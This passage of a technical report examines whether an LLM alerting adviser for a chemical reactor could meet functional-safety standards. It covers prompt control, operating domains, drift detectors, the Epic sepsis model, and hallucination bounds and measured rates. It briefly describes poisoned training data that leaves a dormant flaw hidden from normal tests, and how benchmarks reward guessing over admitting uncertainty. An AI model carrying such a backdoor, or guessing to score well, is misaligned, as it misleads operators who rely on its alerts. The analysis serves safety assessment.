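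On that basis, a language model would be in scope. However, the public descriptions do not mention language models and include no acceptance limits or lists of required techniques. A team choosing a model now cannot use them to decide whether the model would comply.

### A language model bought from a supplier

The reactor team would probably buy a general-purpose language model rather than train one. Under the 2010 edition of Part 3, developers can justify existing software by showing that its makers followed the standard, that it is proven in use, or that an assessment of the available evidence provides enough confidence. The last option is the most realistic for a language model. In the 2025 draft, IEC also moved requirements from a separate specification on reusing existing software into the main text and extended them to the two highest grades of systematic capability.

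TR 5469 calls for configuration control of data throughout the model's life, including its origin, who has access to it, and measures of its quality. A buyer who has none of these records cannot tell whether the training data includes any runaway reactions or describes them correctly. It is also hard to keep test data independent of training data. If the team tests the model on well-known accidents, the investigation reports may already be in its training data. New simulator runs or unpublished plant records would be a fairer test.

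ISO and IEC warn that an attacker can manipulate training data so that a network behaves correctly in normal tests but contains a dormant flaw. They suggest that a little retraining on a protected local data source can help reduce such weaknesses. The plant could do this if the supplier provided the network's parameters, but it would control only the last and smallest part of the training.

Safety software also needs a safety manual. The draft of Part 3 has a mandatory annex on what the manual must contain and how suppliers must justify its claims. Under the 2010 edition, a manual identifies the exact configuration and lists known faults and restrictions on use. General documentation with benchmark scores and advice to check important answers would not serve this purpose. The buyer cannot provide the missing information alone, because it does not know what faults the supplier has found. It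 could write a manual for the complete alerting product, but it would have to support the claims about the model almost entirely with its own tests.

If the supplier changed a hosted model without notice, the plant would be relying on outdated tests. Even if the supplier announces each change, an impact analysis is difficult unless the plant knows what changed. A contract could guarantee a fixed version and six months' notice, but the plant would still have to revalidate on the supplier's schedule when that version was withdrawn. Running a copy on the plant's own computer avoids this, and a checksum can confirm that the parameters are the same. The team would still have to control the software and hardware that run the model, because small rounding differences can occasionally change the next token.

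Rounding also affects repeatability. The team can remove the deliberate randomness by always selecting the most probable token, which makes the output much more repeatable, but rounding can still vary if the computer groups its calculations differently between runs. Repeatability helps engineers reproduce a failure and check a correction. It does not make the model reliable, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time or change its advice when the pressure reading changes from 9.0 to 9.1 bar.

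The prompt is part of the tested configuration, so it needs as much control as the code. Adding a sentence such as "Do not alarm the operator unnecessarily" could stop the model from reporting slow pressure rises, even though the edit looks too minor to need review. The team should keep prompts under version control, limit who can edit them, have a second engineer review each change, and repeat all the tests afterwards.

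The draft of Part 3 gives little specific guidance on prompts. IEC 61508 has guidance on systems that users configure or program, sorted by whether their functions are fixed, limited or open. A general-purpose model with a written prompt is closest to a system with open functions. But the usual programming controls depend on a language with defined rules, and no tool can determine from an English sentence what it will make the model do. The draft also has an annex on data-driven systems, but its main categories concern how many settings a user can configure, so it should not be read as guidance on machine learning.

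### Class II or class III

The argument for class II is that its definition requires engineers to identify additional methods that achieve the desired properties, but not to understand every parameter. Both of TR 5469's class II examples are neural networks. The reactor team could freeze the model, prompt and software, restrict the alert to fixed fields, and then name a method for each property, such as scenario coverage for dangerous rises, reworded notes for stability, and statistical tests for the failure probability.

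The main argument for class III is that naming a method is not enough if the method cannot achieve the property. The buyer of a general-purpose model cannot specify its training data, as the developers in TR 5469's examples can. No known method shows that a free-form paragraph will include every essential fact in every situation. Asking the model to explain its reasoning does not solve the problem. ISO and IEC caution that the information a system provides about its decisions can be clear and coherent but still inaccurate or incomplete.

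Class III is the safer assumption for free-text alerts from a bought model with undisclosed training data. There is a reasonable case for putting a frozen model that fills in a few fixed fields in class II, especially if the required failure probability is as modest as 0.05. The case is weaker than for the camera or the robot because it depends almost entirely on tests of the finished model. If that is not enough, TR 5469 suggests changing the design to separate the risk from the model, which effectively moves the model to usage level C.

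### Certified precedents

A model already certified to a SIL would be a useful precedent only if the certificate covered what the model had learned. TensorRT, which converts trained networks into a form that computers can run efficiently, is the only product that Annex A of TR 5469 describes as certified. TR 5469 does not give the standard or level of the certificate. Because TensorRT is a tool, its certification supports the claim that it converts and runs networks correctly, but it could correctly run a network that misses every pump failure. TR 5469 reports no certificate for the car or robot network in Annex B.

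The IEC leaves product certification to independent bodies. A buyer who sees a language model advertised as "SIL 2" should therefore ask who issued the certificate and what it covers. If it covers the alerts and not just the computer or supporting software, the certificate should identify the version of the parameters, the prompt, the safety function and the permitted conditions of use. The plant can rely on the certificate only within those limits.

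## The operating domain and what happens when inputs change

The reactor team's tests of its alerting model cover only the plant conditions and inputs that the team tried. Carmakers use the term operational design domain (ODD) for the stated conditions under which an automated system should work. With a written ODD, buyers can see where the evidence applies, and the software can check its inputs against the stated conditions.

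### Writing down the domain

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function, where "designed" means "specified". The conditions can concern place, time, surroundings or the system itself, including its speed and computing capability. For example, a motorway assistant's ODD might be divided highways in daylight and light rain, at up to 110 km/h.

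ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the standard ISO 34503, provides a hierarchy of headings for describing an operational design domain (ODD). Scenery divides into zones, drivable area, junctions and so on, and other headings cover weather, illumination and traffic. Developers state the permitted conditions in a format that both people and software can read. The standard also covers monitoring ODD attributes and the target operational domain, meaning the conditions the vehicle is likely to meet where it will be used. If a carmaker specifies a system for light rain and sells it in a city with heavy snow, more testing in light rain will not fix the mismatch between the two domains.

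Under IEC 61508, the team sets the boundary of the plant under study, specifies the physical environment of the safety equipment, and analyzes hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances. Start-up is foreseeable, so the hazard analysis must cover it even if the supplier excludes it from the model's domain.

### A domain for the reactor's alerts

The road headings are little use in a control room, but the team can use the same approach with its own attributes. The values below are invented.

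| Attribute | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Pressure, temperature and cooling flow update every 10 seconds | A reading is missing or frozen, or a sensor is of a new type |
| Plant state | Steady running with both cooling pumps | Start-up, cleaning, or one pump out for repair |
| Feed | Standard mixture at 60–100% of full rate | A trial mixture or a lower rate |
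| Language | English | Another language, or a mixture of two |
| Note format | Up to 200 words, with current equipment numbers | Pasted emails, old numbers or nicknames |
| Alarm rate | Up to 10 conventional alarms in 10 minutes | More than 10, as in a major upset |
| Software | The tested model and prompt | Any other version |

A simple program can check most of these conditions. The alarm limit excludes the moments when an operator may most want help. But if the team has no tests with 50 alarms at once, raising the limit would not make the model reliable with that many.

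The notes are harder to define. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 words. Even if only one in 10⁴⁰ made sense, 10²⁰ notes would remain. A note can also meet every condition in the table and still mislead the model. "CV-3 back the way it was before Tuesday" is short, in English, and gives the valve's current number, but its meaning depends on what happened on Tuesday.

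According to TR 5469, developers can define the boundary as either a space of possible inputs or a profile of real-world usage. An input space suits the sensors. For the notes, the team could build a profile from the last 2,000 log entries. This would show which notes are usual, not which ones the model can handle, and a new employee might write differently on the first night.

The alternative is to replace free text with a form. If operators choose one of 200 equipment numbers and one of six conditions, each line has only 1,200 possible values, and the team can test them all. However, operators can't use the form to record remarks such as "handle feels loose", which may be the most useful clue from that night.

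### The four scenario areas

An ODD defines where a system should work, but scenarios inside it can still be dangerous. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous, as the simulation company Ansys explains in *What is SOTIF*. The table applies these areas to the reactor's model.

| Scenario area | Example at the reactor | Work for the team |
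|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | A cooling valve sticks and the model identifies it | Keep the test and repeat it after changes |
| Known, hazardous | A pump fails, but the model blames a valve named in the notes | Change the system or restrict its use, then test again |
| Unknown, hazardous | Nobody has considered that a contractor's notes use old valve numbers | Look for such cases in varied tests and in operation |
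| Unknown, not hazardous | An unfamiliar abbreviation that the model happens to interpret correctly | None until someone finds it |

Developers shrink the known hazardous area by correcting the behaviour. ISO 21448 lists measures including modifying the system, restricting the function, handing over authority and addressing foreseeable misuse. At the reactor, the team could give the model the pump's own readings, or withhold its diagnosis whenever those readings are missing.

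When someone discovers a triggering condition, the scenario moves from the unknown hazardous area to the known hazardous area and stays there until the team deals with it. A good search therefore makes the list of known problems longer at first. According to the standards association ASAM in *Automotive Industry Insights*, the main goal of ISO 21448 is to provide evidence that the function behaves safely in known scenarios and that further unknown, unsafe scenarios are sufficiently unlikely.

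A team can estimate how often new kinds of scenarios still appear, even though it can't list the unknown ones. Suppose it sorts 300 abnormal events from similar plants by cause and finds 12 causes that occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event has a new cause is about 12/300, or 0.04. If dangerous pressure rises had new causes at the same rate, and the model failed on all of them, these failures alone would account for 0.04 of its 0.05 limit. The estimate assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones.

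Developers also have to decide when the remaining risk is low enough. In ISO 21448, an acceptance criterion defines the absence of unreasonable risk, for example as a maximum number of incidents per hour. Developers argue that they have met the criterion by reaching a validation target, such as an endurance run of a given length without hazardous behaviour. For the reactor's model, the criterion could be the failure limit of 0.05 per demand, and the target could be 59 varied pressure rises without a failure.

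One criterion may need several validation targets, and the team would need a separate criterion for dangerous rises caused by bad advice. The team might also limit false alerts. An annex to the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448 gave an example of how to define and validate an acceptable false-alarm rate for automatic emergency braking, where an unnecessary stop can cause a crash.

The four areas and the two kinds of limit also apply to a control room or a hospital ward, but the available evidence differs. A carmaker can collect driving data from many vehicles, while the reactor has one dangerous rise in ten years. A large hospital sees thousands of seriously ill patients a year, so it can measure how often an alert is right, but doctors may disagree, even afterwards, about whether a patient had the condition or when it began.

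### From one hazard to its test data

The four questions that ISO and IEC suggest about data connect the hazard analysis to the tests. The team can apply them to the pump hazard, in which the alert sends a colleague to a cooling valve while the pump is failing.

The first criterion in TR 5469 is that the data includes the scenario. To meet it, the team describes the scenario by its attributes, such as falling pump output, rising pressure and a note about other equipment, and searches its 400 recorded rises for matches. If the team finds only three, it will need a simulator.

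Second, the test data must cover all reasonable variations, which here include sudden and gradual pump failures, full and reduced feed, and notes that describe the valve as repaired or still faulty. The team also checks the other attributes for accidental patterns. If every recorded pump failure was in summer, the model might learn to associate warm cooling water with pump failure and miss a failure in January. The team could balance the data by simulating winter failures or removing some of the summer ones.

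The third criterion is that the data must be large and diverse enough, so the 59 tests cannot be near-copies of one another. ISO and IEC also advise considering how complex the domain is, because uncontrolled factors such as weather, time and location can shift the data.

To check that results are stable, the team can change "checked valve CV-3" to "had a look at CV-3" and confirm that the recommended action stays the same. This is metamorphic testing, which compares outputs for related inputs and so does not always need a known correct answer. An engineer still has to judge which notes are equivalent, since changing "checked" to "closed" should probably change the advice.

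The evidence ISO and IEC suggest for these criteria depends on each test having a clear, correct expected answer, which is another reason to prefer fixed fields to free text. They also caution that good data does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour, so the team has to test the finished model as well.

### Data drift and concept drift

Even data that meets all four criteria describes the plant only as it was when the data was collected. Later, the distribution of inputs *x*, written *P*(*x*), can move away from the training data (data drift), and the model's performance declines. The relationship between the input and the correct response *y*, written *P*(*y* | *x*), can also change (concept drift).

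If a technician replaces the pressure sensor with one that reads 0.3 bar higher, a normal pressure of 8 bar appears as 8.3 bar, and the model may raise false alerts. Such a change in the input data is called data drift. TR 5469 gives the similar example of a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage, and also mentions seasonal changes and unforeseen input from operators.

Concept drift would occur if the plant adopted a more reactive mixture. At 9 bar with slightly reduced cooling, the operator would have four minutes to respond instead of 40. The readings would look familiar, but the old advice to inspect the valve first would now be dangerous.

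ISO and IEC describe concept drift as accompanied by a change in the input distribution, but their own example contradicts this. In the example, a model uses distance measurements to judge how close a worker may safely come to a machine. When the machine runs faster, the safe distance changes although the inputs stay the same. This is closer to the usual meaning of concept drift, and a monitor that checks only inputs cannot detect it.

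The plant could detect it by comparing alerts with outcomes, but with only one dangerous rise every ten years, this would take far too long. The plant would do better to review the model whenever the mixture or equipment changes. Retraining on newer data may then help, but ISO and IEC warn that updates raise their own safety questions, such as when an update is safe to install and how to detect that it has failed.

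### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert from the health-records company Epic Systems. The model performed worse in an outside test than Epic had reported. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs, and early treatment saves lives. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%.

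The researchers measured an area under the curve of 0.63. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without, so random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It caught the other 843, so about 12% of the flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis. It caught only 183 sepsis cases in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

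The gap reflects a difference in how sepsis was defined as well as any change in patients. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from a clinician's intervention, such as an order for antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition. The reactor team could make the same mistake by marking the start of each pressure rise when the operator reduced the feed. Their model could then score well in tests by warning operators of pressure rises they had already noticed.

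Results also differed between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version in which the area under the curve ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that each site can adjust using its own historical data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems that had all adjusted it this way. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. But the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. At each site's 60% threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients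 had sepsis.

The second version also has a limit that resembles an ODD boundary. Epic advised against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because those scores varied too much. At Michigan, this excluded 30.1% of sepsis cases from the study, so catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of the total.

Alerts can also change the data that researchers use to judge them. If an alert prompts a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, those orders help the patient meet the study's definition of sepsis, which can make the model look more accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still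 used the first.

### Language models and shift detectors

Neither version of Epic's model is a language model. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that language models tolerate mild input changes because they were trained on so much text, but that their performance can drop abruptly with another language or highly specialised jargon. A control-room log full of local abbreviations could cause such a drop.

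One sepsis alert, COMPOSER-LLM, uses a language model to derive some of its predictors. In an early pilot, it detected 68–72% of cases, and 32–36% of its alerts were correct. The review *Transforming sepsis management* still describes the language model's robustness as unproven.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests software that monitors a stream of inputs for signs of change, using classifiers that screen text for harmful content. A test counted as a success if the detector gave an alarm after the inputs shifted and none on a matching unshifted stream. The detector succeeded in 694 of 800 test conditions (86.8%), with false-alarm rates of 2% to 10% depending on the classifier. It eventually gave an alarm on all 800 shifted streams, so the 106 failures came from false alarms.

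The detector needed 28 to 35 steps to detect a shift to paraphrased text for one family of classifiers, and 70 to 86 for another, which used the same kind of architecture as text generators. If each step is one input and the reactor's operators write three notes a day, detection for the second family would take about 23 to 29 days, during which the model would be working with an untested style of note.

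Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe a detector that does not need to know in advance what will change. It treats monitoring as a series of bets. Before each new input, the software guesses what may have changed, for example that more notes now mention contractors, and chooses a function that gives such inputs a high score. The return *r* is the new input's score minus the average score on a set of older inputs. The running total *M* then changes as follows, where λ sets the size of the bet:

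*M*(new) = (1 + *M*(old)) × (1 + λ*r*)

If nothing has changed, the average return is zero and the total grows by about one per input. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, a false alarm therefore takes at least about 1,000 inputs on average, or roughly a year at three notes a day. Suppose the notes then change and every bet returns 0.4. With λ = 0.5, the second factor is 1.2, and a total that starts at zero passes 1,000 after 29 notes, or about ten days.

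The false-alarm guarantee becomes exact only as the set of older inputs grows, although 30 were enough in the experiments. It also assumes that inputs are independent, but pressure readings taken minutes apart are not independent, and neither are five successive notes about the same repair.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on clinical notes drafted by AI at the University of California, San Francisco, using data from 60 days before and after a known model update. Their adaptive detectors found the change substantially faster than detectors with a fixed measure. The new drafts were shorter and better organised, so clinicians had to restructure them or delete unnecessary material less often. Many of the doctors considered the change an improvement, so an alarm from such a detector is a reason to investigate but does not by itself show that the model has become unsafe.

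These detectors detect lasting changes, so they cannot show whether a single night is unusual. The plant needs a check on each input for that, and even a good check would raise many false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 of the model's 52,560 inputs a year is outside its domain. A check that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would give about 50 correct warnings a year and more than 2,600 false ones, or about seven a day. Fixed limits on sensors and plant states would cause far less trouble, so the team should use them wherever it can.

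### Leaving the domain

When a car leaves its operational design domain (ODD), ISO 21448 calls for a fallback in which the driver takes over or the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside. The reactor's advisory software can do neither, because the operator is already in control and the software has no connection to the plant. It can only tell the operator to stop relying on it. A hospital may have no general safe state to fall back on, since stopping a treatment can harm the patient.

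The software should not simply go blank when its inputs leave the operating domain, because operators learn to treat a blank screen as a sign that nothing is wrong. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a dangerous rise has begun, and that the software detects 95% of such rises and almost never gives a false alert. If the software is working within its domain and shows nothing, the chance falls to 0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9), or about 0.6%. If it is outside its domain and shows nothing, the chance is still 10%. An operator who cannot tell these two cases apart may underestimate the danger by a factor of about 18.

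The screen should therefore always show whether the adviser is working and, if it is not, give the reason, such as "Not monitoring: start-up". It also needs a visible clock or a separate watchdog, because a frozen computer could leave "Monitoring" on the screen after monitoring has stopped. For planned changes such as start-up, the operator should see the message early enough to arrange closer supervision.

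A detector trained on normal nights to flag unusual inputs may switch the adviser off just when the operator needs a warning, because a dangerous pressure rise is itself unusual. When the adviser is switched off this way, the software should withhold the model's diagnosis and show a fixed message with the current readings and the procedure to follow. Conventional alarms should keep working whatever the adviser's status.

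Dangerous pressure rises outside the adviser's stated domain still count as demands. If 30% of all dangerous rises occur during start-up, which the adviser does not cover, the alert and operator together fail on at least 30% of demands unless something else warns the operator, and their allowance was 10%. The plant would need another measure for start-ups, such as a second operator who watches the pressure gauge, even if the model made no mistakes during steady running.

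## Invented and omitted content in generated alerts

An alert can be wrong even when every input is inside the stated domain. The model may write that the cooling pump has stopped when it is running, despite accurate readings and a clear shift note. This is a hallucination, meaning generated content that the input or the facts do not support. An alert can also mislead by omission, for example by reporting the rising pressure but not the falling cooling flow.

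### Contradiction, addition and omission

| Error | Example at the reactor | Most dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of the input | Cooling flow has fallen, but the alert calls it normal | The operator has no time to look at the gauge |
| Unsupported addition | The alert cites a second sensor that does not exist | It makes a wrong diagnosis more convincing |
| Omission | The alert leaves out the falling cooling flow | Nothing else draws attention to the missing fact |

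A program can catch many contradictions by comparing the text with the sensor data. Additions are harder to catch because the data may contain nothing to compare them with. Nothing on the screen shows when an alert has omitted something.

Which kind of error is worst depends on the plant's other safeguards. An omission is especially dangerous when the model is the only alarm. If the trip and relief valve meet the target without the model, a contradiction or an addition can do more harm, because it may prompt an action that starts a pressure rise.

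Some additions are reasonable inferences. In the control-room example, the model suggested that someone had left a valve partly closed, although the inputs did not include this. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict grading of medical notes wrongly treats such reasoning as fabrication. The reactor team should decide which inferences count as invented content before testing, because a supplier who relaxes the definition after seeing the results can lower the measured rate of invention without improving the model. Perhaps the team could allow an inference only if the alert labels it a possible cause and the readings make it likely.

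Sources also define the technical terms differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or reality. Fraunhofer IKS's *LLM Hallucination Detection and Interpretability*, written from a safety-engineering viewpoint, uses "extrinsic" for errors about information supplied to the model and "intrinsic" for errors that arise inside it. A contract that forbids "intrinsic hallucinations" could therefore require quite different tests depending on which definition is used.

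### Random output with a fixed cause

A hallucination is a systematic failure under IEC 61508 and a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448, with a triggering condition in the input. Although the software picks tokens partly at random, a hallucination is not a random hardware failure, because no component has worn out. For a given input and configuration, the probability of each possible message is fixed, apart from small rounding effects, and is the same in every copy of the model.

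With random sampling, *F*(*x*) in the earlier formula for the probability of failure on demand can be between 0 and 1. If three in ten messages for the same readings are dangerously wrong, *F*(*x*) is 0.3.

Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, because the software always picks the most probable token. Suppose the pump is failing, and the model gives "valve" a probability of 0.6 as the next word and "pump" 0.4. The alert wrongly names the valve 60% of the time with ordinary sampling and every time at temperature zero. If the probabilities were reversed, temperature zero would remove the error, so *F*(*x*) can move to either 0 or 1.

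In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had GPT-4 write medical notes with the temperature set to zero and the random seed fixed. Doctors still found 191 hallucinated sentences.

### Facts seen once in training

Some hallucinations follow from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied calibrated models, which roughly means that the statements a model generates with a given probability occur about that often in real text. They considered arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch, that a reader cannot infer from any rule.

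The argument uses the Good-Turing estimate, which earlier gave the chance of a pressure rise with a new cause. If 20% of the facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of the facts in further text will be new. A calibrated model has to leave roughly that much probability for statements it has never seen. It cannot tell which of these are true, and far more of them are false, so most of that 20% produces falsehoods. With a training set of *n* documents, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is

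hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*.

The bound holds for at least 99% of training sets, assuming all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a related version of the bound becomes vacuous when the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen statements.

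### From classification errors to generation errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result to other errors by comparing generation with a yes-or-no question: is this statement valid? Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. A test consists half of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half of errors picked evenly from *E*. The language model becomes a classifier if a program accepts every statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If this classifier is wrong on a share err_iiv of the test, the model's own error rate satisfies

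err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration, as the difference between the probability that the model and the training text give to the accepted statements.

To prove the bound, suppose the classifier accepts a fraction *f* of the errors. The model assigns each accepted error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it generates accepted errors with a probability of at least *f*. Suppose the classifier also rejects a fraction *g* of the valid text. The model must then generate rejected statements with a probability of at least *g* − δ. At most |*V*|/|*E*| of this probability can fall on valid statements, because there are at most |*V*| rejected valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest falls on rejected errors, and adding the accepted errors gives err ≥ *f* + *g* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ. The test is half valid statements and half errors, so err_iiv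 is (*f* + *g*)/2.

If the classifier is wrong on 10% of the test, |*V*|/|*E*| is 0.01, and δ is 0.02, then the model generates errors at least 17% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in training, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is an approximation for very large training sets. Their full theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion.

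### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers train the model further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks work against this. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

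Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should abstain. They support the argument with a proof and their survey of benchmarks, not with an experiment that trains models under both scoring rules.

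The reactor team's evaluation could have the same flaw as the benchmarks. If the team chooses between two models by counting correct causes in 59 scenarios, a model that guesses will score higher than an otherwise identical one that reports "cause unknown".

### Abstention and source text

Asgari and colleagues suggest that hallucination may be an intrinsic property of current language models, but the theory does not establish this. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple counterexample, a program that answers from a fixed database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise replies that it doesn't know. Their bound implies that a model without errors must be badly calibrated, and training after pretraining can cause that miscalibration.

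A model that always reports "cause unknown" invents nothing, but as the reactor's only alarm it would fail on every demand. So although the theory allows a model with no hallucinations, such a model can still fail as a safety function.

The bound also matters much less when the facts are in the input. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a text it has been given, because software that can check the output against that text can filter out such errors. This applies to the reactor's readings and valve numbers if the plant supplies them. Without an equipment list, a model that has to say where valve CV-3 is must rely on its training data, which probably contains nothing about this plant.

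An alert can also be wrong when the input contains the answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in steps, gave the correct count of one, which suggests that a better model can avoid this kind of error. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, so their results don't include a rate for omissions.

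### Measured rates

Medical summarization is one of the well-studied tasks closest to writing an alert. Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments, each on 25 transcripts of primary-care consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence of the resulting 450 notes, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They judged 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%) to be hallucinated, and 84 of these could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The notes omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions could have had the same effect.

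Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm, because 44% of hallucinations were serious, compared with 17% of omissions. But serious omissions were more than three times as common per note (0.64) as serious hallucinations (0.19). Of the 191 hallucinations, 56 were negations, which typically contradicted what someone had said in the consultation.

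Rates per sentence also look much smaller than rates per document. If errors occur independently, a rate of 1.47% per sentence means that an average note of 29 sentences has about a 35% chance of containing at least one hallucination. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *CARE* that 42% of summaries in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* had at least one, so the two results are closer than they first appear. Differences in counting may also explain part of the range from 1.47% to 61.6% that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports for medical summaries. At Asgari and colleagues' rates, a three-sentence alert would contain a serious hallucination about 2% of the time, which is two-fifths of the reactor model's 0.05 limit.

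Changing the prompt could greatly reduce or increase serious errors. In 25 notes, one set of changes, including an instruction to mark missing information as "unknown", reduced serious hallucinations from four to one and serious omissions from 24 to 10. When the researchers instead had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, serious hallucinations rose from four to 25. A version with fixed fields had two serious hallucinations and no serious omissions. However, finding no serious omissions in 25 notes is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with serious omissions in up to 11% of notes. Even that limit may be too low, because the researchers had refined their prompts on the same transcripts.

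Bedi and colleagues used a newer model, Llama-3.3-70B, again at temperature zero, and had GPT-5 label the errors. Across five kinds of medical and biomedical text, the model hallucinated 4.4% to 8.5% of its summary sentences. Of the five, radiology reports are the most similar to an alert because they average only eight sentences. When summarizing them, the model hallucinated 6.6% of its sentences and omitted 9.3% of the source sentences. The omission rate reached 61% for hospital discharge summaries a tenth as long as their sources, probably as much because of the compression as because of any mistake by the model.

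People also disagree about omissions. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions from 25 generated hospital summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of them, but both confirmed only 71. Even by the stricter count, 24 of the 25 summaries left out something important.

Two studies of stroke care report errors that resemble those in a harmful alert. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports mean hallucination and omission rates of 33.6% and 38.5% for a single model that recommends treatment, and 20.6% and 24.5% for a system of several cooperating agents. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23% to 25% in summaries of procedures to remove blood clots. Of these errors, 45% concerned the side of the affected vessel. The procedure reports repeat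 vessel names and sides so often that a model can easily combine them wrongly, just as it might name the wrong valve when a plant log is full of similar valve numbers.

The most encouraging result comes from industrial monitoring. In *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026), two language models reported cyberattacks on a simulated copy of a control system. In a run of 1,400 time steps, they gave no false alarms outside the four attack periods, while the comparison detector wrongly flagged 273 steps. But a separate rule decided when to call the language models, and a filter removed physically implausible reports, so the result applies to the models, rule and filter together. One run with four attacks is also too little data to estimate how often rare errors occur.

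GPT-4, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini (one of the two models in the industrial study) are well behind the leading models of late 2026. A newer model may do much better, but the plant would have to test it on the plant's own alerts.

### Errors in published alerts

In January 2026, a US National Weather Service office posted a wind forecast for part of Idaho on a map showing towns that do not exist. One of them, "Orangeotild", had a 10% chance of high winds. Mellen's Washington Post story *‘Whata Bod’*, named after another of the towns, reported that the agency had confirmed using generative AI to make the base map. The reported errors were in the place names, not the wind forecast, but residents need both to be correct.

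The evidence about Citizen, a US crime-alert app, is weaker. 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* (August 2025) relies on three unnamed sources, who described alerts that went out before any employee had checked them. In one of these alerts, they said, "motor vehicle accident" had become "murder vehicle accident".

In December 2025, CrimeRadar, an app that uses AI to summarise emergency radio traffic, reported that someone had shot a 17-year-old in Columbia, Missouri. Police said the app had transcribed radio calls from other jurisdictions, according to ABC 17 News' *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report* (2025). The alert also referred to "Genevieve County", which does not exist in Missouri, although the state has a Ste. Genevieve County (KBIA, 2025). The error in the county name could have begun in the transcription,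 before any model wrote a summary.

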